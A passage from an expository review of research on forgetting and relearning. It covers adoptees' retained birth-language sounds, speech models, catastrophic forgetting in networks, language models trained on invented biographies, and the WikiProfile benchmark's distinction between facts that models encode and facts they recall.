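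Retraining doesn't always reveal an advantage. Oh and colleagues tested 19 adoptees from Korea two or three weeks into a beginners' Korean course at an American university. The adoptees in the course distinguished Korean consonants better than 19 other adoptees who had never taken one, but the course itself could explain the difference. Their 19 classmates who were not adoptees are a better comparison because they took the same course, and the adoptees' lead over them was too small to be statistically significant. More than half of these classmates had grown up with two languages, which may have helped them.

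Timing may explain some of the differences. Choi and colleagues mention an earlier study of students who had been learning Korean for about two years, in which adoptees again had no advantage in hearing speech sounds. If a trace mainly speeds up the first stage of relearning, the controls could have caught up by then. In another study that Oh and colleagues review, American children adopted from India improved at distinguishing two Hindi consonants after only 64 training trials, while controls who started at the same level did not.

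A group that is ahead throughout an experiment provides weaker evidence of savings than one that learns faster. In *Effects of early language exposure on speech category learning and speaker identification*, Deschamps, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that adults adopted from China identified tones better than French speakers throughout a task with feedback. This suggests that the adoptees retained something, but they may have started with more knowledge rather than learned faster.

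Adoptees seem to retain more knowledge of their birth language's sounds than of its words or grammar. In *Evidence for Preserved Phonetic Sensitivity to Lexical Tones in Chinese International Adoptees*, Chang, Perrachione and Lim compared nine adoptees with 21 English speakers and 21 Mandarin speakers. The adoptees distinguished tones better than the English speakers, but were no better at processing the meaning of Chinese words. Six of the nine had studied or encountered Mandarin since their adoption, so their advantage with tones may not date from infancy. In a Swedish study that Oh and colleagues describe, adoptees relearning Korean were worse at judging grammar than Swedes who had studied it for longer, but a third of the adoptees distinguished speech sounds better than any of the Swedes.

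### A speech model that lost its German

Researchers can train the same network with and without a birth language, which they can't do with a child. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lost but not erased*, using models that turn recorded speech into text. Each model had 109 million weights, with a 12-layer encoder that processed the sound and a decoder that produced the text.

The simulated adoptees trained on German for 8,400 steps, enough to transcribe about 86% of words correctly, and then switched abruptly to French. One control group trained on English before switching to French, and another trained only on French. Children may become less able to learn with age, but the models did not, because the size of their training steps stayed constant after an initial warm-up.

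To track the loss of German, the researchers connected the changing encoder to the original German decoder and measured how accurately the decoder predicted the next piece of a word. After 4,000 steps on French, accuracy had fallen to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% the decoder scored with shuffled sound, so it was now relying almost entirely on the preceding text. Accuracy could also fall if the encoder had kept information about German in a form that the old decoder could not use. By the end, the simulated adoptees were about as accurate in French (93.6%) as the models trained only on French (93.7%).

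All the models then trained on German until they reached 70% accuracy. The simulated adoptees needed 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models and 12.8% fewer than the models that had started with English. These figures imply that early training on English saved only about 2% of the steps, even though English and German are closely related. Most of the adoptees' savings therefore came from their early training on German, rather than from having learned another language first.

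To find the source of the advantage, the researchers used linear probes, which identified German speech sounds better in the simulated adoptees than in French-only models, mainly in the first four of the encoder's 12 layers. The models first trained on English had a smaller advantage in the same layers, which suggests that part of what survived was useful for related languages in general.

Plantinga and colleagues also compared which German recordings the models represented as similar to one another. On a scale where 0% is the similarity between a German model and a French one, and 100% is the similarity between two models of the same language, the simulated adoptees' first four layers were still 8.3% of the way towards a German model, compared with 6.3% for the models that had started with English. The uncertainty ranges overlap too much for this comparison to separate a memory of German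 from a general benefit of related languages, but the relearning test separates them better.

To test this more directly, the researchers exchanged groups of layers between simulated adoptees and French-only models, let the combined models adjust to French for 2,000 steps, and then taught them German. Exchanging the first four layers reduced the adoptees' advantage the most. The paper's summary says the advantage "disappeared", but the results section reports only that the gap was smallest after this exchange.

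Even a complete disappearance of the advantage would be hard to explain. The exchange gave the French-only models the adoptees' early layers, so if those layers carried the whole advantage, it should have moved to the French-only models rather than vanished. The later layers may also have contributed, or the adjustment to French may have weakened the trace. The exchange also left out the decoder, which had trained on German too.

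Longer training on German did not always leave a stronger trace. Averaged over four pairs of languages, the trace in the early layers peaked when training on the first language lasted about 5,000 to 6,700 steps, and was slightly weaker after longer training. The Dutch study of people likewise found no extra benefit from staying longer in Korea, although the resemblance may be a coincidence.

Plantinga and colleagues argue that later layers build on the early ones, so changing the early layers would disrupt the later ones. Their models show that lasting traces of a first language can arise without a biological period of special sensitivity. Children may still have such a period, and the experiment did not test grammar, where the theory predicts weaker traces.

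### Relearning the same tasks repeatedly

Hetherington and Seidenberg used savings to study catastrophic forgetting in 1989, the same year McCloskey and Cohen published their experiments with sums. Zhou credits this work with helping to qualify the early results. A network that fails every old question may still relearn the answers quickly, in which case it has lost less than its failure suggests.

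*Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (Davidson and Mozer, 2019) studied how a network relearns the same material many times. The network answered yes-or-no questions about pictures of coloured shapes, such as whether a picture contained a red object. Training had ten stages, each adding one question. Half of the examples in a stage were for the new question and the rest were for the old ones. The stage ended when the network reached 95% accuracy on all the questions.

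The effort needed to bring an old question back to 95% fell with each round of retraining, roughly following a power law. Under such a law, doubling the number of rounds always reduces the effort by the same proportion. Davidson and Mozer also copied the network at the start of each stage and trained the copies on the new question alone. The more often an old question had been retrained, the more slowly the copies forgot it.

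The experiment had no control network that went through the same stages without one of the questions. From the third question on, the network also learned new questions faster and faster, so it was getting better at this kind of task in general. That skill would speed up relearning even if the network had retained nothing specific to an old question. The results show that practice makes relearning faster, but not how much of the improvement comes from memory of a particular task.

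### Memory of one pairing

Separating memory from familiarity is even harder for a single fact. Suppose a language model is taught that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, loses the fact, and then relearns it quickly. The speed might come from a surviving link between the band and the club, but it might also come from having seen either name before, practice with questions about first gigs, or familiarity with the wording. Comparing the model with a control that has never seen any of these would not show which one was responsible, because the two models differ in all of them.

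Zhou addressed this problem with invented facts in a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Each fact paired a name and a type of question with one of eight possible answers. Zhou calls the pairing a binding. The model could encounter the material for a fact in three ways, as in this example:

| History | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| Taught | Myrorak's element is zoridium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
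| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha | Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

The control history contains both "Myrorak" and "zoridium" but never connects them. The wrong-answer history includes the question about Myrorak's element, but with a different answer. Every fact appeared in each of the three histories across separate training runs, so a few easy facts could not favour one history.

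All the models then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts. After 100 steps, Zhou made copies and taught each one a single fact, using two statements with new wording. The main measure was how much the odds of the right answer rose over the first 16 steps, relative to the seven other possible answers:

savings = gain for taught facts − gain for control facts.

Both gains are changes in the natural logarithm of the odds. Savings averaged 0.177 over three runs, so relearning multiplied the odds of a taught fact by a factor about 19% larger than the factor for a control fact. Savings were clearly positive in all three runs.

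Practice with the question does not seem to explain the difference, because the wrong-answer facts gained no more than the control facts (average difference −0.002). However, the wrong answer may have interfered with the right one and cancelled a benefit from practice. A better control would use the same question without consistently teaching any particular answer. Zhou leaves this control for later work.

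The forgetting was also incomplete, because when relearning began, the odds of the right answer were still about 50% higher for taught facts than for control facts. Measuring each fact's gain from its starting level removes this head start from the score, but facts that start higher might improve at a different rate. Zhou adjusted for the starting level in two ways, and the savings remained positive. Both adjustments are reliable only if enough taught and control facts started at similar levels.

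This problem is hard to avoid, even with methods meant to make the model forget completely. One method brought the two histories almost level, but only by damaging the model so badly that it could no longer predict ordinary text from the stream. Zhou had also planned to treat the histories as equal if the models' answers differed by less than a set amount. That limit was smaller than the difference between models with the same history and different random choices in training, so even identical histories would have failed the test.

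In Ebbinghaus's terms, the savings were modest. A taught fact reached 90% probability about 0.69 steps sooner than a control fact. Completely new facts took just under four steps, so the savings were about 18% of the steps needed to teach a new fact. Zhou tested the models after two steps and after four but not in between, and had to estimate when they crossed 90%, so the percentage is less certain than the measured gain in the odds. It also comes from one small model that needed very little teaching.

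The savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 from step 50 to step 250 of the new training, even though the gap in ordinary answers first shrank and then grew again. So over this range, how much the model seemed to have forgotten did not reliably predict how much earlier teaching helped it relearn.

### When relearning is no faster

A taught learner that relearns no faster than its control may still have a trace, because other effects of past training, such as suppression or loss of plasticity, can hide it. Ordinary learning can also hide a trace. In Davidson and Mozer's experiment, learning the first question slowed learning of the second. If B's target in the two-fact example were 2 instead of −1, the learner would keep the same trace of A but need 27 steps to relearn it, while a learner trained only on B would need 14 to learn A.

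The test may also be too coarse or come too late to detect a difference. Testing Zhou's models only after 16 steps would have shown almost none, since both kinds of fact were close to fully learned by then. The test would also show almost no difference if general knowledge let the control learn the material in a step or two.

An experiment that finds no savings can still show that earlier teaching makes little practical difference to relearning by the method used, provided it tests many learners from the first steps onwards and the range of uncertainty is narrow. Another method, such as smaller training steps or different examples, might still reveal a trace of the earlier teaching. Even if every method found no savings, the results would not show whether the learner had lost the knowledge completely or never acquired it.

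Positive savings show that something survived to make relearning faster, but not that the learner still stored the whole fact, because relearning supplies the answer again. If a fact returns after training only on other old facts, that is stronger evidence that it was still stored, because the training never supplied the answer.

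## Language models trained on invented facts

Researchers need to know exactly what a learner was trained on, and when, to tell whether a fact came back without further teaching. They rarely know this for a model trained on web text. For example, they can't be certain how often the text mentioned the first gig at the Boardwalk, or whether later training repeated it. Many researchers therefore invent people, write short biographies of them and train models on those.

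### What invented people make possible

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used a program to invent people, giving each a name and a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Curtis Chase Emley, for example, was born in Elk Grove, studied at Kansas State University and worked for HP. A model can learn these facts only from his biographies, because facts about other people don't help it guess them. The sixth fact, the city where he worked, is the exception because it depends on his employer.

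Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to follow how a small model learns such facts. They tested it on sentences worded differently from those in training, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence. They also calculated the lowest loss a model could reach without knowing anything about individuals. With 200 equally common birthplaces, for example, the best such a model can do is give each a probability of 1/200, for a loss of about 5.3. A lower loss means the model knows something about particular people.

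Learning went through three phases. The model quickly learned how common each answer was, matching this baseline. Its performance then stayed at that level for a long time, even as training continued on biographies of the same people. After this plateau, it began to connect people with their own attributes. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the model has seen the facts many times but hasn't learned them yet, so its wrong answers are not evidence of forgetting.

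The plateau seems to be the time the model needs to learn to link the question back to the name. Attention is the part of a language model that selects which earlier words to draw on. When Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. Some facts are also harder to learn than others. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), models trained on a mixture of biographies and web text did worse on birth dates than on other attributes, since a date combines a day, a month and a year.

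As soon as the model had learned about the people in its training text, it began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. Its loss on these unseen people rose above that of a baseline based only on how common each answer was. It was still less confident about them than about the people in its training text, so its confidence is a partial clue to whether a fact was ever taught.

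Zucchet and colleagues then trained the model only on facts about new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. Further training on people already in its training data did not cause this damage. In one experiment, such training raised accuracy on 120,000 rarely mentioned people from about 50% to nearly 70%.

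The researchers concluded that new facts corrupt the stored ones. The attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, and a tiny network without attention, trained to link random keys to answers, behaved similarly. This evidence places the damage in the part of the model that stores associations. It does not show that the old facts were gone, because nobody tried to recover them.

### The recovery test

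Zheng and colleagues trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 people, then on questions about the same people, such as where Curtis Chase Emley worked. The questions taught the model to answer in a set format but added no new facts. This stage covered all 100,000 people according to the main text, but only the first 50,000 according to an appendix. The model was then trained on questions about 20,000 new people.

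Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps. Each step used 48 questions, so by then the model had seen about 7,200 of the 120,000 new questions, or 6% of a single pass. Zheng and colleagues doubted that this could erase what the model had learned in 80,000 steps of training on biographies.

To check, they saved copies of the model at many points in training, trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the tested half returned to nearly 100% for copies made during the first 150 steps, and was still 96% for copies made at the end of the new training.

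A model never trained on the biographies would fail this test. Retraining on half of the people can teach it how to answer a question about an employer, but not who employed the people in the other half. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time for the field of study, which has 100 options, and less often for the birth city, university or employer. The test is therefore much better evidence of memory than a probe trained on labelled photographs.

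The two accuracies came from different measures, but this can't explain the recovery, because the recovery was measured by the stricter one. Zheng and colleagues tracked the collapse by the probability the model gave to the first word, or piece of a word, of the right answer. For the recovery, they required the whole answer to be correct. A model can often get the first word right without knowing where someone studied, because 115 of the 300 universities begin with "University of".

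The missing 4% suggests that the new training also destroyed some knowledge. Zheng and colleagues' formal definition of spurious forgetting requires performance to recover completely, so taken literally, it excludes their own main result. It makes more sense to say that most of the loss was spurious.

Reducing the step size delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, so an unlucky choice of training settings does not explain it. At the smallest step size, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps. It did depend on how much there was to learn, since the model forgot little when each new task covered only 20 or 200 people.

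### Task alignment and frozen layers

Zheng and colleagues say the model lost its "task alignment", meaning its ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. They write task performance as the sum of task alignment and underlying knowledge. The sum shouldn't be taken literally, since a model with perfect knowledge and no way to use it would score zero.

The explanation leaves a puzzle, because the new questions had the same format as the old ones. A model that was still answering questions about employers can hardly have forgotten how to do so. Zheng and colleagues argue that a model can adapt to the same kind of question in more than one way, and that the way it found while learning about new people did not work for the old ones.

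Their evidence is the directions in which the weights moved. The first 150 steps on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier question training had, which suggests that these steps were undoing that training. Later steps moved the lower layers, those closest to the input, in very different directions. Zheng and colleagues therefore froze those layers during the new training.

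| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Lowest 8 layers frozen | 39.7% | 99.9% |
| Lowest 7 layers frozen, training stopped early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 50% of old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Freezing the lower layers raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44% without using any old data. Reaching 44% also relied on stopping training once the model answered more than 99% of the new questions correctly, because forgetting continued late in training. The model still got more than half of the old questions wrong, although the recovery test suggests that it stored nearly all of the answers. So the lower layers are involved in the loss of access, but freezing them only partly prevents it.

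### Forgetting that reverses by itself

In the recovery test, the model needs practice on old questions before it can answer others. Palit and colleagues found a case in which new facts alone were enough. They split the possible answers for each attribute, such as the list of employers, into two halves, and built four sets of invented people:

| Set | People | When the model sees them | Where their answers come from |
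|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | First training | One half |
| B | 2,000 | First training | The other half |
| C | 500 | Later training | Both halves |
| B′ | 500 | Later training, instead of C | The same half as B |

The model trained on A and B together until it recalled every fact. Copies then trained on either C or B′, with no replay. Training on C made the model forget A and B slowly and steadily. Training on B′ hardly affected B at first, but recall of A collapsed to 12% in about 50 steps. Recall of A then partly recovered as the model learned the new people, before declining again, slowly and permanently. Palit and colleagues call these stages collapse, recovery and erosion.

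A repeat of the experiment used a model that also had feedforward layers, which ordinary language models have and the main model lacked. Recall of A fell to 53%, returned to 93% and later declined to 75%. B′ could not have retaught A, because it was about different people and none of their answers came from A's half.

Traces of the facts in A also remained at the worst point of the main experiment. When Palit and colleagues ranked only the answers in A's half, the right one still came first for 86% of the facts. Each half held between about 64 and 110 answers, so guessing would put the right one first about 1% of the time. The model still usually matched each person to the right employer among those in A's half, but it ranked an employer from B's half above all of them.

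### Why a common shift hides old facts

To find the cause, Palit and colleagues built a much smaller network that only links keys to answers, called an associative memory. A key is a list of 128 numbers that stands for a question about a particular person. It has two parts:

key = √α × shared part + √(1 − α) × individual part.

The shared part is the same for every fact, just as questions about employers have similar wording, while the individual part is random. Both have length 1, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the overlap between any two keys is about α, which was 0.5 in the main experiments.

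One layer of weights turns the key into a hidden state, a normalisation step rescales this state to a fixed length, and another layer scores each of 32 answers. As in the language model, there are sets A, B and B′, here with 128 facts each.

In the two-fact example, learning B changed the answer to A by the overlap between the inputs times the error on B. The same rule applies here. Every new fact moves the hidden state of every old fact, and because all the overlaps are about α,

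movement of each old hidden state ≈ −α × average error of the new facts.

The error is the direction in which changing the hidden state would raise the loss. The right-hand side doesn't depend on which old fact is moving, so all the old states move together. Palit and colleagues call this the common shift. Whatever the 128 new facts have in common reaches every hidden state with a weight of 0.5, while the error of a single new fact reaches its own state with a weight of 1/128. The network therefore learns what the new facts have in common long before it learns the individual facts.

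The answers for the new people all lie in B's half. At first the network spreads its guesses about these people over both halves, so the average error pushes it towards B's half. This push also affects its answers about the people in A. Suppose that the right answer for someone in A scores 5, the next best answer in A's half scores 3, and the best answer in B's half scores 2. If the shift adds 4 to every answer in B's half, the best of them now scores 6, which is higher than the right answer's 5. The answers in A's half keep their order, and subtracting the 4 would put the right answer first again. At the lowest point of the collapse, the small network answered only 17% of A's questions correctly, but it ranked the right answer first within A's half for 93% of them.

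### Why the shift reverses

Normalisation keeps the total length of a hidden state fixed, so a larger shift makes the individual part shorter. If the individual part has length 3 and a perpendicular shift has length 4, the whole state has length 5. After rescaling, the individual part is 3/5 as long as the whole state, whereas without the shift it would be the whole state.

This shift helps early in training, because the individual parts of the new facts point strongly to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, those parts point to the right answers and the shift interferes with them. Training then removes the shift to improve the new answers. The old states move along with the new ones, so the old facts become readable again.

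Palit and colleagues turned this argument into an equation for the size of the shift, s. It assumes that all new facts have the same shift and that their individual parts have the same length, σ:

growth rate of s = α√d × σ(σM − sm) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2).

Here d is the number of units. M measures how much moving further along the shift would favour the right answers to the new questions over the network's current predictions, and m measures the same for the individual parts. At first M is positive and m is negative, so s grows. M soon falls close to zero, because the shift can favour the right half but not the right answer within it. The shift keeps growing until m becomes positive, and then shrinks towards σM/m. If M is 0.1 and m is 2, this is only 0.05σ. The pull weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear, so some of the shift can remain. Without normalisation the growth rate is αM,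 which has no term to pull the shift back.

Removing each ingredient from the small network had the predicted effect:

| Change | Recall of A during training on B′ |
|---|---|
| None | Collapses, partly recovers, then erodes |
| Less shared structure in the keys | Falls more slowly, until only gradual forgetting remains |
| New answers from both halves | Declines gradually |
| No normalisation | Collapses and never recovers |

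Erosion has a different cause. The individual parts of the keys overlap slightly and at random, so each old fact also drifts towards the answers of the new facts whose keys are most like its own, and nothing reverses this drift. Two methods that prevented or reduced the collapse did little about this permanent loss. When Palit and colleagues blocked the shared direction at every training step, A never collapsed, but its recall after 5,000 steps was 45%, compared with 51% in ordinary training. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

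### Taking the shift out of trained models

In the language model, the common shift was largest when recall of A was lowest, and it shrank as recall returned. This fits the theory but is only a correlation. Training on B′ also changed many other things, and one of them might have caused both the shift and the collapse in recall. If an intervention that removes only the shift restores recall, then the other changes were not enough to cause the collapse on their own.

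Palit and colleagues averaged the change in answer scores across all facts in A about the same attribute, then subtracted that average. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow erosion. In the version with feedforward layers, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%. Keeping only the average change produced a collapse and recovery, though a shallower one. The correction was the same for all 2,000 people, so it can't have supplied information about where any of them worked, and that information must have survived in the model.

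The theory also predicts that the collapse ends when the model has learned enough about the new people, however many steps this takes. With 500 new people, the lowest point came anywhere between step 34 and step 100 as step and batch sizes varied, but the model always recalled 36–44% of the new facts at that point. With only 125 new people, it recalled 89% of them at the lowest point.

The next test used OLMo 2 1B, a released language model with about a billion weights. The old facts were 422 real ones, and the model initially recalled 87%. It then learned about either 250 invented people or real products whose manufacturers it didn't know. No new answer began the same way as an old one. To remove most of the shift, Palit and colleagues calculated how each table of weights had changed since the start and subtracted the strongest single pattern in that change.

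| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, pattern removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, pattern removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Subtracting a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. This control doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that subtracting part of the change just rewinds the training, since subtracting all of it would restore the original model and its old facts. Palit and colleagues therefore compared the edited model with an earlier stage of ordinary training that had learned equally many new facts. With real products, when both knew 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the ordinary model 73%. When both knew 66% of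 the new facts, the edited model recalled 79% of the old ones and the ordinary model 72%. The edit did more than rewind the training, but the evidence is weaker than in the smaller model because the edit puts back some of the original weights.

Recall recovered without help only after training on invented people. Palit and colleagues suggest that a model can't infer a person's employer from an invented name, but can narrow down a product's maker from the kind of product. A car is likely to come from a carmaker, so the shift remains useful and training never removes it. The two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and this was the only pretrained model they tested.

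Recall of the old facts rose to about 93% in the first 30 steps, before the collapse. The model had initially got 54 of them wrong, but for 47 of those it already ranked the right answer above all the other possible answers and had continued the sentence with something else. All the facts it began to recall were among these 47, so training had made it more inclined to give an answer but had not taught it those facts.

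### What the mechanism leaves unexplained

The common shift may be what Zheng and colleagues observed as a loss of alignment, as Palit and colleagues suggest, but the two sets of results are not fully consistent. Zheng and colleagues drew the answers for old and new people from the same lists, which is closer to training on C. By Palit and colleagues' account, that should cause only gradual forgetting, yet accuracy collapsed in 150 steps. The earlier experiments involved far more people and differed in other settings, so another kind of common shift may have caused the collapse.

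The findings weaken Zucchet and colleagues' case for corruption. In Palit and colleagues' main model, restoring the weights that control where attention goes removed only 11% of the common shift, while restoring those that control what attention passes on removed 84%. So the nearly unchanged attention patterns that Zucchet and colleagues observed could come from a shift that merely hides old facts. Someone would have to run a recovery test on their model to find out how much it had actually lost.

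### Facts taught one at a time

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught released models invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold. For each fact, the model trained either on the same statement repeatedly or on 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions and consequences. After 20 facts, a model with 4 billion weights correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts when trained on repeated statements and 46% when trained on varied examples.

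How well the model retained a fact depended on how it learned later ones. After it learned ten later facts from repeated statements, it correctly answered 8–9% of questions about the original fact, regardless of how it had learned that fact. After it learned the later facts from varied examples, it correctly answered 44–48%. Repeated statements also changed the weights more, so the benefit of varied examples may come partly from smaller weight changes rather than from variety.

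In three runs that taught the same 20 facts with repeated statements, the researchers found 54 cases in which the model could no longer use a fact in any answer. Learning a fact had made its statement more probable, and in these cases a median of 69% of this increase remained. About the same share of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. This resembles a shift towards new answers, but O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show the facts were recoverable. Some of the remaining probability might also come from the model's familiarity with this style of statement, which the later facts would have reinforced. Testing a statement in the same style that the model had never been taught would show how much. Even with varied examples, accuracy on unrelated benchmark questions fell from 81% to 62%, so some failures may reflect general damage.

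### From invented facts to skills and ordinary text

Hidden knowledge can't fully explain forgetting when a model has no storage capacity left. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that a language model can store about 2–4 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 6 million weights holds at most 3 megabytes. They trained two models of this size, one on about 20 words or word pieces per weight and the other on 17,000, and then trained both on Spanish, with a penalty for changes to each model's predictions on text it had generated.

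The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. A small model trained on both languages from the start until it stopped improving also couldn't do well at both, so the order of training did not cause the trade-off. In Störk's division, this is capacity loss, which better access to stored knowledge would not remove.

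Marek and colleagues also taught a smaller model to add numbers, reverse digits, sort them and add with a remainder, one skill after another. The model lost each earlier skill completely when trained without replay, but lost none when it replayed practice problems it had generated itself. It therefore had room for all four skills, but the experiment doesn't show whether the lost ones were hidden or erased.

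Other results from larger models are compatible with hidden knowledge but don't establish it. Zheng and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on eight varied tasks, including mathematics and programming, and freezing its three lowest layers raised the average score from 47.4 to 53.2. When they taught a model a series of edited facts instead, freezing one layer after the first task helped, but freezing three throughout made the results worse. Because freezing layers limits changes to the weights, it could reduce forgetting whether the knowledge is erased or only hard to access. *CapTrack* (2026) found that models trained further on legal material lost knowledge mainly in mathematics and programming. Some of the mathematical ability returned after the models were then trained on preferred answers. They may have regained access to it or learned some of it again.

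Even counting what a model has lost is harder when the facts aren't invented. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) compares answers to each question before and after a stage of training, so that gains on some questions don't hide losses on others. Answers can also change by luck. A model that guesses among four options both times will go from right to wrong on about 19% of questions without forgetting anything, so the calculation has to account for the number of options.

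A more natural invented world would help narrow the gap. *FictionalQA* (2025) proposes repeating Zucchet and colleagues' experiments on its own fictional material instead of biographies. But richer material also makes the recovery test harder to interpret. The test works because a model can't infer one invented person's employer from another's. Facts in ordinary text often support one another, so practice on half of them may help a model work out the rest. With a skill such as addition, practice on half of the problems directly teaches the other half. A model that recovers may therefore have either remembered the material or learned it again, and only a comparison with an untaught control can show which.

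## Missing and inaccessible facts in released language models

Outsiders cannot run most of the tests described so far on the leading language models. A probe requires access to a model's internal activity, and an untaught control requires a record of what the model was trained on. Most leading developers provide neither, so outsiders have to question a model and infer from its answers whether it stores the fact about the Boardwalk.

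Calderon and colleagues designed knowledge profiling for this situation. They ask a model several questions about the same fact and classify the fact by which questions the model can answer.

### Ten questions about one fact

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each fact. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

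Two of the ten questions test whether the model has encoded the fact, meaning it stores the fact in some form. One gives the article's text up to the bassist's name and lets the model continue. The other gives the same text and then asks for the name. Four more questions omit the text. Two are direct questions, which ask for the bassist, and two are reversed questions, which ask for the band. Each pair has one version close to the article's wording and one in everyday language. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

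Each model answered every question eight times and passed it if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tests, and as known only if the model passes all four open questions. The models answered the open questions both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model generates text about a problem before answering. The encoding tests never allowed reasoning, because a model might use it to work out a fact it did not store.

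With made-up scores, the fact about Love and Money might come out like this:

| Test | Right answer | Correct out of 8 | Correct out of 8, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the article | Bobby Paterson | 7 | Not tested |
| Article, then a question | Bobby Paterson | 8 | Not tested |
| Direct, article's wording | Bobby Paterson | 7 | 8 |
| Direct, everyday wording | Bobby Paterson | 6 | 8 |
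| Reversed, article's wording | Love and Money | 5 | 7 |
| Reversed, everyday wording | Love and Money | 3 | 6 |

The model has encoded the fact but fails the last question without reasoning, so it does not recall the fact directly. With reasoning it passes all four questions, so the profile is "recall with thinking". Two more correct answers to the last question without reasoning would have changed the profile to "direct recall".

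The next table defines the five profiles and gives the share of facts in each for three of the 13 models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were among the strongest models tested. The version of Gemma 3 shown has 27 billion weights.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
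| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The leading models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26–34% of all facts despite having encoded them (the paper's introduction gives 25–33%). In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without it. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, rather than storage, now limits the best models' accuracy on factual questions.

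Larger models mainly encoded more facts. Encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has a billion weights, to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Some of that rise was unavoidable, since a model can only fail to recall facts that it has encoded.

Rare facts seem to show the same contrast between storage and recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of the articles and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Of the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues take the difference between these gaps, 5 points for encoding and 21 for recall, as evidence that rare facts are mostly stored but hard to recall. Proportionally, however, rarity affected encoding more. Encoding failures were 11 times as common for rare facts as for popular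 ones (5.5% against 0.5%), while failures of direct recall were 2.4 times as common (36.7% against 15.4%).

### How much of the gap the test creates

A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four open questions correctly. This difference would produce a gap between facts encoded and facts known even if all the questions were equally hard. For example, a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would count as having encoded 99% of facts but knowing only 66%.

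Real passes and failures are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but it is still large enough to matter in the published figures. GPT-5 did not directly know 35% of the facts it had encoded. The figure would have been 17% if it had needed to pass only the two direct questions. The larger models failed only 15–30% of the unknown facts in both directions. For most of the others, a model with a "recall failure" could answer the question correctly in one direction.

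Calderon and colleagues tried five other pass marks, and their main conclusions held. Even when a model had to be right more than 99% of the time to pass, the leading models had encoded nearly all the facts. The choice of pass mark therefore doesn't explain the results, but every version still required one pass for a fact to count as encoded and four for it to count as known.

The 17% is better evidence of inaccessible knowledge, because the direct questions have the same answers as the encoding tests. But the article's text, which averages 116 words, might help a model guess an answer as well as remember it. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to discard facts that were easy to guess, and only 36% of the candidates passed this and related checks. Yet one example of an acceptable fact they gave that model was that a refurbished stadium in Athens hosted the first modern Olympics,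 which a model could guess from the mention of Athens.

Tulving and Pearlstone estimated the effect of guessing from the answers of people who had not heard the list. The equivalent here would be a model that had never read the article. The smallest Gemma 3 model had encoded 14% of the facts by this test, so guessing can't have contributed more than that to its score, but a stronger model would guess better. A fairer comparison would test a model on facts that became known only after its training ended.

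WikiProfile also covers facts that models are unusually likely to have learned. Developers are likely to include Wikipedia in their training text, and even its least viewed articles cover subjects notable enough for an entry. The 95–98% figure therefore does not apply to facts from local newspapers or specialist manuals, where missing knowledge may still be the main problem.

### Two readings of the reversal curse

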